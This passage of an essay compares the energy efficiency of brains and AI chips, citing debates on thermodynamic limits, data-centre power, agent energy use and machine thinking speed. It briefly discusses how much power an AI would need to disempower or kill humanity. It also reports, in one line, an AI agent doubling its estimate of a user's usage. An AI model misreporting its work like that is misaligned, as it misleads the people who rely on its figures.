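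Cannell's last estimate is of the energy needed for wiring. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, which is about the size of a molecule. Each tile has to copy a bit to the next, and doing so reliably takes up to 1 eV. That is about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre of wire (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or 10 femtojoules with lower voltages and a lot of error correction. The wires in real chips use about this much. The brain has around a million kilometres of wiring, and if each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total.

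Synapses and wiring together then need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, so a 12-watt brain uses 6 to 60 times the minimum. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. A much smaller brain would have shorter wires, so he allows for a few orders of magnitude of improvement if the size can change.

He cross-checks the result against graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. By his estimate, a 2021 GPU used roughly 10 to 100 times the minimum energy for its own circuits, and performed about as many operations per second as a brain while using 30 times the power. If the GPU is that close to the limit, the brain must be closer. But this argument holds only if he is right about how many operations the brain performs, and Carlsmith's range for that number spans a factor of 10,000.

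### What thermodynamics doesn't require

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil accepted most of Cannell's descriptions of real machines but denied that physics imposes any of the three energy requirements.

A reliable bit needs a high barrier while the computer is using it, but the energy in the barrier doesn't have to turn into heat afterwards. A machine can recover some of it, and only kT ln 2 has to be lost. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, discussed this kind of recovery in the same paper that Cannell cited for the 1 eV figure.

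A computer also doesn't have to multiply with analog currents. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a machine that erases both inputs erases only 16 bits. DaemonicSigil rounds the energy needed to erase each bit up to 0.02 eV and gets less than 0.32 eV for the multiplication. Cannell's figure of about 6,000 eV is nearly 20,000 times higher. If the noise in a synapse turns out to be useful, the energy needed is even lower, because a machine can gain energy by taking in random bits from its surroundings.

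Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space. It carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever slows it down can recover the energy that set it moving.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include brains and the machines people can build now. He considered reversible computers an exotic possibility that almost nobody was working on, and optical signals too bulky to replace the short wires that fill a chip. When another reader objected that "thermodynamic limits" sounds like a much stronger claim, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

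He also argued, in an addition to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computers too, since the energy used to pump ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with superconducting or optical machines. This is a fair reading of the passage, but Yudkowsky could have meant a plain count of erasures at kT ln 2 each. Half a million is a reasonable result for that count for any kind of machine.

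DaemonicSigil then ran a simulation to test whether erasure that uses little energy can also be reliable. It models a particle that hops at random among a few states whose energies the operator can raise and lower. Forcing the particle over a high barrier, as in one of Landauer's own models, used about 20 kT. In a more careful procedure, the operator first moves the particle to states with no barrier between them and then erases the bit there. This used 0.81 kT, a little above the ideal 0.69 kT, with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, but it took about 1,200 times as long as the particle's typical hop.

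Cannell objected that the apparatus for raising and lowering the barriers is also made of particles, and that the simulation leaves out the energy the apparatus uses. DaemonicSigil suggested a spinning wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim. The two argued at length over whether the wheel would erase a bit held in memory, but never agreed.

Frank later joined the discussion and said that his 1 eV figure was for conventional designs, which discard the energy of their signals. In theory, a more complicated procedure can bring a machine closer to kT ln 2, but it generally takes longer, and the control mechanism can use substantial energy that most analyses ignore. Frank wanted someone to analyse a concrete device in detail. Until somebody does, DaemonicSigil has the better case on the physics, and Cannell is right to doubt that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

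### The prize contest

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* began a contest that attracted more than a hundred comments. In July 2023, its organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, announced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and the physicist Steven Byrnes had each won $150. Cannell paid part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, rewarded new and substantial technical arguments and left readers to judge who was right.

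Even so, he had become much more sceptical of Cannell's view, which he had once liked enough to give a talk about. He thought that treating a wire as a row of tiles was probably invalid, though much of Cannell's writing on trade-offs in the design of brains and computers still seemed sensible to him.

Byrnes made the strongest objection to the tile model. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he explains that the voltage rises along the whole length of a short chip wire practically at once. The pieces of metal in the wire therefore never hold different bits, so no bit has to be copied or erased from one piece to the next. The energy goes into charging the wire, which acts as a capacitor together with whatever metal is nearby. That energy grows with the square of the voltage.

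Chips use far more voltage on their wires than the wires need. An ordinary transistor takes about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of around 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the electrical noise in a wire. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. Since energy use rises with the square of voltage, the wires use about 500,000 times as much energy as they need, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

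To avoid the waste, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters, one at each transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates for such a switch, including microscopic mechanical switches and transistors based on quantum tunnelling. He believes at least some rest on sound physics, but he doesn't expect any of them to reach a commercial chip soon.

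Erdil had suggested looking for a cable that broke Cannell's tile-based bound, and another contributor, spxtr, found a commercially available one, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. If 1 watt of signal goes in at a frequency of 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out at the other end and 906 are lost as heat. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel allows the cable to carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as the lower end of his range.

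Cannell defended his claim by pointing out that a thick cable is no use inside a chip. He regretted using the word "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off, in which wires that are both tiny and fast have to use about this much energy. He took it as evidence that brains and chips have similar figures despite their very different histories and materials. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence, and a less remarkable one than it looks. Some of the brain's wires fall below Cannell's range. Merkle calculated that an impulse in an insulated nerve fibre uses 5 femtojoules to travel a millimetre. If it carries one bit, that is half of Cannell's lower figure.

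Cannell's argument about cooling had a different flaw, because it assumed that a shrunken brain could lose heat only by radiation, as in empty space. On that assumption, a brain a tenth as wide that gave off the same heat would reach about 1,180 kelvin. But blood cools the brain, and fans or liquid cool chips, so another reader redid the calculation for heat flowing into something colder. Halving a brain's width would halve the length of its wires and so the energy they use. Half the heat would then cross a quarter of the surface, which doubles the heat through each square centimetre, but the heat would travel only half as far. On these assumptions, the smaller brain would be no hotter than the larger one.

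The reader wasn't confident that this would work in practice, and Cannell pointed out that shortening the wires would not reduce the energy that synapses use. So a smaller brain would probably still be harder to cool. That is a problem for a brain cooled by blood at 37 degrees, but a data centre can use colder coolant.

Cooling the computer wouldn't get around the Landauer limit, though. At a tenth of room temperature in kelvin, each erasure needs a tenth as much energy, but a perfect refrigerator needs nine times that smaller amount to pump the heat back up to room temperature, so the total is the same.

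### Who is right about which limit

DaemonicSigil is right about the physical limit, and Yudkowsky's number is about the right size. There is no known minimum energy for a computation that erases nothing and has no time limit. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. If the brain needs 16 erasures per synaptic operation, it uses between 250,000 and 2.5 million times that minimum. If it needs 300, it still uses more than 10,000 times the minimum.

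Cannell is right that a reliable bit in an irreversible machine takes about 1 eV, some 50 times the Landauer limit, and Frank's account of conventional designs supports him. His factor of ten is less secure because it also depends on analog multiplication at 8 bits. A simple digital multiplier has about 300 gates, or 2,000 transistors. If each transistor used 1 eV per multiplication, the total would be 2,000 eV, and the brain would use roughly 40 to 400 times as much. Cannell would add about ten wire segments per transistor at 1 eV each, which raises the digital total above 20,000 eV and makes analog more energy-efficient. But those segments are the tiles that Byrnes showed to be a poor model of a wire.

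Wiring certainly uses some energy, and a synapse also stores its strength and adjusts it as it learns, which a bare multiplier doesn't do. The brain probably uses between ten and several hundred times the minimum energy needed for irreversible computing. That would still allow conventional hardware to be much more efficient than the brain, though nowhere near a million times more efficient.

Yudkowsky doubted that the brain could be even that close. During the contest he pointed out that a single signal at a synapse involves about 10,000 transmitter molecules and then thousands of ions, all of which the cell has to pump back. He couldn't see how this process could be within a factor of 1,000 of the limit. Cannell answered that the synapse needs many particles because it computes with some precision, but Yudkowsky thought this still didn't explain why it needed 10,000. The digital multiplier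 above suggests that the job doesn't require that many, at least in a machine not made of biological material.

All of these figures assume that a machine must do what synapses do to rival the brain. A commenter on the award post objected that synaptic operations don't measure anything the brain achieves. FLOP/s does measure results. A person takes minutes to multiply two floating-point numbers by hand, which is less than 0.008 FLOP/s, and almost any chip is faster on a tiny fraction of the power. Nobody knows the minimum number of operations needed for harder kinds of thought. Even if Cannell's bound is correct, it applies only to machines that think the way a brain does.

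### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's B200, one of the main AI chips of 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and performs up to 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the amount Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, gets 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which makes it nearly 40 times as efficient as the chip. Carlsmith's full range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the low end, the chip would be nearly three times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end, the brain would be nearly 4,000 times as efficient as the chip.

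Many AI models run well on much less precise numbers, which take less energy to multiply. With 4-bit numbers, the B200 reaches about 9 × 10¹² operations per joule. Nvidia rates the B200's successor, Rubin, which it presented in January 2026, at up to 5 × 10¹⁶ of these operations a second. If Rubin draws about 2 kilowatts, that is 2.5 × 10¹³ per joule, within a factor of about three of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. But a 4-bit operation is worth less than a 16-bit one, and these are peak rates that chips seldom sustain.

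These chips are at least as wasteful as the brain, relative to the physical limits of computing. A 16-bit operation on the B200 uses 2.8 million eV, about five million times the minimum energy needed to erase both inputs.

Chips fall short of their peak largely because they store numbers in one place and multiply them in another. Cannell calculated how much energy moving the numbers would take for a network the size of a brain. Its connection strengths would fill about 10¹⁵ bits, and on a large GPU each bit has to travel about 3 centimetres from memory. Reading them all once would take 3,000 joules, so reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, not counting the power needed for multiplication. His figure for energy per millimetre is reasonable for present chips, whichever theory of wires is right. A chip that serves many users can share each reading among them, which reduces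 the energy used per user. In a brain, each synapse stores its own strength and does its own multiplying, so the strengths don't have to be moved.

Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it. Many of them also send signals only when needed, as the brain does. Intel's Hala Point, introduced in 2024, is one of the largest such systems, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second and draws up to 2,600 watts, which works out to about 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The brain performs between 8 × 10¹² and 8 × 10¹³ per joule, making it roughly 50 to 500 times more efficient at its own kind of operation.

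Analog chips also copy the brain by multiplying with currents, as synapses do. Most of the designs Cannell reviewed in 2022 worked at less than 8 bits, and the best came close to his minimum energy for a synapse only at less than 4 bits. He expects engineers to need brain-like hardware to close the remaining gap with the brain. But he doubts that it will be very viable until ordinary chips have mostly stopped improving, or that it will ever completely replace GPUs.

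Of these, only reversible chips could get below the irreversible limit, and they are at a much earlier stage. In 2023 Cannell described the field, with some exaggeration, as Frank and a few graduate students. Frank has since joined the start-up Vaire Computing, which in 2025 tested a chip that recovers and reuses part of the energy in its signals. Recovering half of the energy only doubles a circuit's efficiency. A thousandfold gain would require recovering 99.9 percent, and the circuits that control the recovery also use energy.

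A reversible chip also has to run slowly. When a circuit charges a wire gradually, the energy it loses as heat is inversely proportional to the charging time, so running ten times slower cuts the loss per operation by about nine tenths. But it then takes ten times as many circuits to do the same amount of work each second. That tradeoff is worthwhile if electricity is expensive and chips are cheap, but not if an AI developer is short of chips.

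## What AI gains by using more power than a brain

One simple reply to these comparisons of brains and chips is that the owner of an inefficient machine can buy more power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, made this point to Cannell in the comments on *Brain Efficiency*. He imagined an AI that used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, but was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. He argued that nobody would care about the extra energy. Energy efficiency, he said, matters in the same sense as "cheese efficiency", since an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable either.

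Ten thousand times a brain's 12 watts is 120 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power costs $12 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in several American states.

Cannell's own figures were lower still. *Brain Efficiency* describes a system of 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 brain-sized agents on about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per agent. Power and cooling would cost $2,000 a year for each agent, and renting the hardware would cost between $5,000 and $20,000. By the end of the exchange, both men accepted that a machine a billion times less efficient than the brain would be hopeless, but that one a thousand times less efficient would not. Cannell agreed that energy would hardly hold back the first human-level AI, but he thought it would hold back a superintelligence.

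### Birds, jets and a brain the size of a factory

Another LessWrong user, Vaniver, compared brains to birds. A bird may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and can carry more passengers. Cannell answered that electricity is cheap but not free, so its cost still becomes a constraint as machines grow.

The comparison between birds and jets shows that an efficient design need not be the most capable one. But more food would not make a bird fly faster. Engineers had to find a design that could turn thousands of times a bird's power into speed. Extra electricity likewise helps only an AI design that gets better with more computing.

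Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the boldest version of the reply in 2023. He wrote that even if Cannell was right about the brain, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and easily outcompete humanity. He thought the output of a single power plant would probably be enough.

Cannell called this wildly ridiculous. A typical power plant produces about a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million GPUs, but by his count Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year. The data centre would also cost over $100 billion. He doubted that the resulting AI could easily disempower humanity, even with 100,000 copies running.

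Companies have since overcome the practical obstacles. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Amazon built it for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, less than half of Cannell's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. Cannell's doubt about what a gigawatt of AI could do to humanity has held up so far, though a site that serves millions of customers is a poor test of it.

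### A gigawatt, counted two ways

Cannell supposed that the best AI design for GPUs would need ten of them, drawing 10 kilowatts in all, to match one person. He also supposed that an AI capable of killing everyone would need the brainpower of ten billion people, because it would face a civilisation with computers and AIs of its own. At 10 kilowatts per person matched, that AI would need 100 terawatts, several times humanity's total power use. Ten billion human brains, at 12 watts each, need 0.12 terawatts.

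Critics in the thread rejected the figure of ten billion human-equivalents. One thought it too high by a factor of at least 100,000, because the world economy coordinates people so badly. Another pointed out that at any given moment most people are stacking shelves, driving or relaxing, rather than working on problems that would matter to a superintelligence. Dividing ten billion by 100,000 leaves 100,000 human-equivalents, which would need one gigawatt at Cannell's figure of 10 kilowatts each. The two sides could therefore agree on every hardware figure and still disagree about whether one power plant is enough.

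A gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 83 million brains at 12 watts each. If AI needs 10 kilowatts to do one person's work, the data centre does the work of only 100,000 people. Estimating its workforce from the brain's power use would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than 800.

The gap between AI's power use and the brain's shrinks as chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the power needed to run one human-equivalent would fall from 10 kilowatts to 12 watts in 20 years. A gigawatt would then run 83 million human-equivalents. Cannell similarly expects that one power plant will eventually run 100 million brain-like AIs.

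Nvidia's latest figures suggest that 10 kilowatts may already be too high. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia rates 100 megawatts of its Rubin chips at 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second, so a gigawatt site would perform 2 × 10²². If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second match a brain, the site could run 20 million human-equivalents on 50 watts each. At 10¹⁷, the top of his mechanistic range, it could run 200,000 on 5 kilowatts each.

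These are peak rates, and memory limits the number of different minds much more tightly. The same 100 megawatts of chips hold 11 petabytes of fast memory. Cannell put a brain's connection strengths at about 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, so those chips could hold only about 88 different networks of that size, and a gigawatt site about 880. To run millions of human-equivalents, the gigawatt site would have to run many copies of the same networks or use much smaller ones. Present models are much smaller. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion connection strengths, which fit in about 1.5 terabytes.

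### What AI used in 2026

A single chip already draws far more power than a brain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, which relies on an unofficial source, Nvidia raised the power rating of each Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, about as much as 190 brains use. The next largest data centres after New Carlisle are Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Microsoft plans to finish a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin in 2028. These figures exclude cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

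A chatbot uses very little energy to answer a simple question. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, published in *Joule*, gives a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large, well-run services. A brain uses 0.6 watt-hours in three minutes, so anyone who takes longer than that to write the same answer uses more energy than the chatbot.

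*More than MACs* (2025) makes a similar comparison for single words. It divides the brain's power by the speed of human speech, which gives about 6 joules per word, and finds that language models on ordinary GPUs use that much energy or less. The comparison counts all the power the speaker's brain uses, although that brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating a body.

Agents use far more energy. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. At each step, the model processes its growing record of the task again. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, the programmer Simon Couch (2026) estimated that a median session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses 41 watt-hours, and that a median working day with two or three agents running at once uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours.

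In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather also estimated how much energy his own use of an AI agent took over eight weeks. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96 percent of the text the model processed was earlier material that the agent was rereading. A median session used around 0.6 kilowatt-hours and an average day around 3.0, though the true figures could be half or double these estimates because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' energy use.

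Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Where Does the Energy Go?* by measuring a server's power use directly. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task, or about 35 minutes per task at that power. GPUs accounted for only 56 percent of the power, and the rest went to processors, fans and power-supply losses.

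But the server handled one task at a time, and its hardware sat partly idle while the agent ran tests. It used 63 times as much energy per unit of text written as the same machine did when serving many chat users at once. At the chat rate, writing the text for one bug fix would take about 13 watt-hours. A real service couldn't get that low, because agents have more to reread than chat users, but a company with thousands of customers should use much less than 0.83 kilowatt-hours per fix with a model of this size.

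In ten hours of work, a person's brain uses 0.12 kilowatt-hours and their whole body uses about 1 kilowatt-hour. Hausfather's median session therefore used five times as much energy as a brain uses in that time, but less than a whole body uses. If the session saved him only one hour of work, it used 50 times as much energy as his brain would have used in that hour, and six times as much as his body. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) calls the energy use of agents largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task, which would also count the energy wasted on failed attempts.

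The human side of the comparison also includes the energy used to supply food. A reader of Cannell's posts calculated that American brains use 6.6 gigawatts at 20 watts each, while the American food system uses about 500 gigawatts. That is roughly 1,500 watts per person, or 15 kilowatt-hours in ten hours. However, people eat whether or not they work, and a full account of the AI's energy use would have to include the energy used to make its chips.

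These measurements give another way to estimate what a gigawatt can do.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per human-equivalent | Human-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell's assumption in 2023 | 10 kW | 100,000 |
| Cannell's sketch in *Brain Efficiency* | 1 kW | 1 million |
| Hausfather's session, if it does one hour of human work | 600 W | 1.7 million |
| Hausfather's session, if it does ten hours of human work | 60 W | 17 million |
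| Rubin's peak rate, if a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 50 W | 20 million |
| The brain itself | 12 W | 83 million |

The two rows for agents apply only to work that agents can already do, and Hausfather still had to direct and check them. He caught one doubling its estimate of his usage. For that kind of work, Cannell's 10 kilowatts looks 17 to 170 times too high. Nobody can say how much power a full human-equivalent needs until an AI can do everything a skilled person does.

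### The energy that goes into training

Training a model also takes energy. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Americans use about 10 kilowatts each, counting every kind of energy, so the run used about 350 million kilowatt-hours.

A human brain uses 3,150 kilowatt-hours in its first thirty years. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as 110,000 brains use in that time, or about 13,000 whole bodies at 100 watts each. If heating, cars and schools are also included, the training run used about as much energy as 4,000 Americans use in a year, which is equivalent to 200 American childhoods of twenty years each.

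Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defended the industry along these lines in February 2026, saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He has a point about total energy use, because a developer trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it has chips for. If Grok 4 did the work of 110,000 trained people, its final training run would have used no more energy per person than their brains did, and on the most generous count 200 people would be enough.

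However, the final training run accounts for only part of the computing used to develop a model. Ostrovsky cites estimates that final runs at three AI companies, including OpenAI, used less than a quarter of the computing that went into research and development. Companies also replace their models every few months, while a trained person may work for forty years.

The brain is far ahead of machines in how well it learns, and the number of copies is irrelevant to that comparison. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe brains as learning and adapting over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI. The gap comes partly from hardware and partly from the amount of computing. Ostrovsky estimates that a recent frontier training run used around 10²⁶ FLOP, 10 to 1,000 times Cannell's estimate for a person's first thirty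 years.

Some people object that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and if each had run a brain for thirty years, those brains would have used about 900,000 times as much energy as Grok 4's final training run. That is an overestimate because many of them died young, but including their animal ancestors would make the total far larger.

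Evolution is more like the research that produces new AI designs, including all the failed experiments, than like a training run. It supplied the brain's design and its ways of learning. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to specify the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, and nobody is born knowing Mandarin or calculus. AI models had a head start too, because they learn from text that billions of educated people wrote.

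One commenter on LessWrong raised another problem with using a single upbringing for comparison. Most people can't become the world champion at Go, however long they train. Asian Go schools have taken in tens of thousands of children to find a few players of that standard, and each champion stays at the top for five or ten years. A Go program reaches that level in one training run and never declines. For rare abilities, the human side of the comparison should include everyone who trained and fell short.

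### Skilled work on 20 watts

Carl Shulman, a researcher influential in AI, reasons in the opposite direction from Cannell. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he treats the brain's low power as proof of what is possible. The brain already does skilled work on 20 watts, or about a fifth of a cent's worth of electricity an hour, and millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour for that work. If computers ever match the brain's efficiency, their work would be worth some 50,000 times the cost of the electricity they use.

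Shulman then estimates how much of this work sunlight could power. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 to 10 percent would give every living person about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 human-equivalents. If each human-equivalent worked 8,760 hours a year at $100 an hour, the work done for each living person would be worth about $44 billion a year at today's wages, which Shulman rounds up to $50 billion.

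Wages would collapse long before each person had 50,000 workers, so the calculation measures how much work would get done but is a poor guide to what anyone would pay for it. It also assumes that computers are as efficient as brains. But the incentive to build AI doesn't depend on that assumption, because even at Cannell's 10 kilowatts, an hour of skilled work would cost $1 in electricity.

The chips would cost more than the electricity. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour in total. Ten kilowatts would power four or five of them, at a total cost of about $16 an hour. Even a human-equivalent AI that used more than 800 times as much power as a brain would cost far less than a $100-an-hour professional, provided it could do the job.

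Shulman expects companies to respond by making chips as fast as they can. When he gave the interview, Nvidia's H100 cost around $30,000, and he thought it performed roughly as many operations per second as a brain. A professional on $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours. Buyers could therefore pay several times the normal price, enough for chip makers to recover the cost of new factories in one year instead of many. Factories would still take time to build, but expansion would be worthwhile at almost any price.

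Shulman's main evidence against his own view is the history of computing. Each doubling of the world's computing power has increased the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling, so ten times as much computing brought in about 1.6 times as much money. Shulman explains this by the narrow range of things computers could do. They replaced the clerks who did arithmetic by hand, and after that, a billion times more arithmetic was worth little without other skills. He expects each doubling of computing power to double revenue or more once AI can replace people at nearly everything. His forecast is plausible, but it depends on AI becoming good at the remaining tasks, which more power alone may not achieve.

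### What ten times the computing buys

Ten times the power can run ten times as many copies of a model. For work that can be split into independent tasks, such as answering customers, output should rise about tenfold, but making a single model more capable is harder than running more copies.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, is proportional to the computing used in training raised to the power of −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore reduces the loss by about 11 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Even a small drop in loss can still mean the difference between failing a task and doing it reliably.

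Later gains came partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it said it had increased both this training and the model's thinking time by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. On a difficult school mathematics competition, the score rose from 74 percent for the earlier o1 to 92 percent for o3. OpenAI had also improved its methods, so the extra computing doesn't explain the whole increase. Nearly every comparison between one year's models and the next has the same difficulty in separating the effect of more computing from that of better methods.

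Extra thinking time also has diminishing returns. Jin and colleagues (2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, found that longer reasoning and voting among several answers used more energy for smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, extended thinking raised the energy used per competition problem by 75 percent.

How much these gains matter depends on the task. Shulman gives weather forecasting as an example where they help little, because weather is chaotic and each extra day of accurate forecasts takes exponentially more computing. In chess and Go, machines play far better than the best people. For other tasks, he uses wages as a rough guide. A university degree can double what people earn, and a graduate degree can quadruple it. He thinks a million years of education could plausibly raise earnings to 4 to 16 times a typical graduate's, but surely wouldn't multiply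 them by 10,000.

That is a guess, and wages are a crude measure of ability. If it is about right, much of the benefit of extra power would come from running more AI workers roughly as good as the best humans, and a smaller part from making each one better. Millions of additional first-rate researchers would still change society greatly.

### Chips, money and power stations

The electrical power needed to train a leading AI model has roughly doubled each year, and Poleg estimates in *Frontier training power draw* that the largest runs use over 100 megawatts, as much as eight million brains. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would increase it tenfold in just under two years.

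Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. A gigawatt running all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700 million. The hardware that uses it costs $30 billion, or $6 billion a year if it lasts five years. Electricity is therefore about a tenth of the total, which roughly supports Kokotajlo's claim that it is under a tenth.

Quartz (2026) reports that the four largest cloud companies spent $413 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. If all of the 2026 money went into buildings and chips for AI data centres, at $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 15 gigawatts. At the same rate, Cannell's 100 terawatts would cost $4,400 trillion, nearly forty times what the world economy produces in a year.

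A developer with money and chips may still wait years for a connection to the grid, so some build their own power supply. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. A frontier training run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and the largest American power plant can generate only about 7, but companies could link several sites by fibre-optic cable. Ostrovsky therefore thinks supply will probably keep up.

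Yudkowsky and Soares agree that power is unlikely to stop AI. In *But won’t we run out of data*, a page of their book's online supplement, they point out that a whole human runs on 100 watts, so nothing fundamental prevents a general intelligence from doing the same. They also expect better algorithms to reduce how much computing AI needs. The human example shows that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't show how to build one in silicon or how long that will take.

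If recent trends continue, American AI data centres could draw 100 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as all the human brains in the world. That would support ten million human-equivalents if each used 10 kilowatts, or about 170 million if each used 600 watts. Another tenfold increase would take 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average output of all US power stations today. After that, developers could add more power only as fast as people or robots could build power stations.

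## How much faster machines can think, and what copies add

A developer with spare power can run each AI faster or run more copies of it. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise speed and estimate that AIs on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than people. So far AI companies have gained more from copies, largely because chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory.

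### Why neurons are slow

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and a spike travels along the fastest nerve fibres at up to 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at around a billion cycles a second, and signals travel through their wires at roughly half the speed of light. Chips are thus about a million times faster on both measures, as Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency*.

The brain's low voltage explains only part of why neurons are slower than transistors. Transistors running at 70 millivolts, as neurons do, could still switch about a thousand times faster than a neuron fires. Cannell thinks energy is the main reason. By Lennie's figures, one spike uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. If all 19 billion neurons in the cortex fired 100 times a second, their spikes would use about 330 watts, more than three times what the whole body uses at rest.

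Muscles may be another reason brains did not evolve to run faster. The largest mammal brains have several thousand times the volume of the smallest, but brain rhythms have similar frequencies in all of them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a possible explanation from neuroscientist György Buzsáki. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar windows of time, whatever the size of the brain. An animal that could plan a thousand movements in the time it takes to make one would gain little from the extra speed. This limit would not apply to an AI that writes software or proofs, because that work doesn't depend on muscles.

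### A thousand switches for every spike

Yudkowsky and Soares get their figure by assuming that doing the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor switches, one after another. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, so a chip could do the work of a million successive spikes in a second. A fast neuron fires about 100 times a second, which would make the chip 10,000 times faster.

Critics objected that 1,000 operations is far too few, because a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses. The total work does exceed 1,000 operations, but many circuits can do it at the same time. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 20,000 transistors but only around eight clock cycles. If 10,000 multipliers work side by side, other circuits can add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, for 14 rounds. At eight cycles a round, the multiplication and addition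 together take about 120 cycles, well within the allowance of 1,000.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares present the calculation as an illustration of what physics permits, not a design. They concede that a brain with its rules wired permanently into circuits couldn't learn. They also say nobody knows how many successive steps it would take to determine whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it took well over 1,000.

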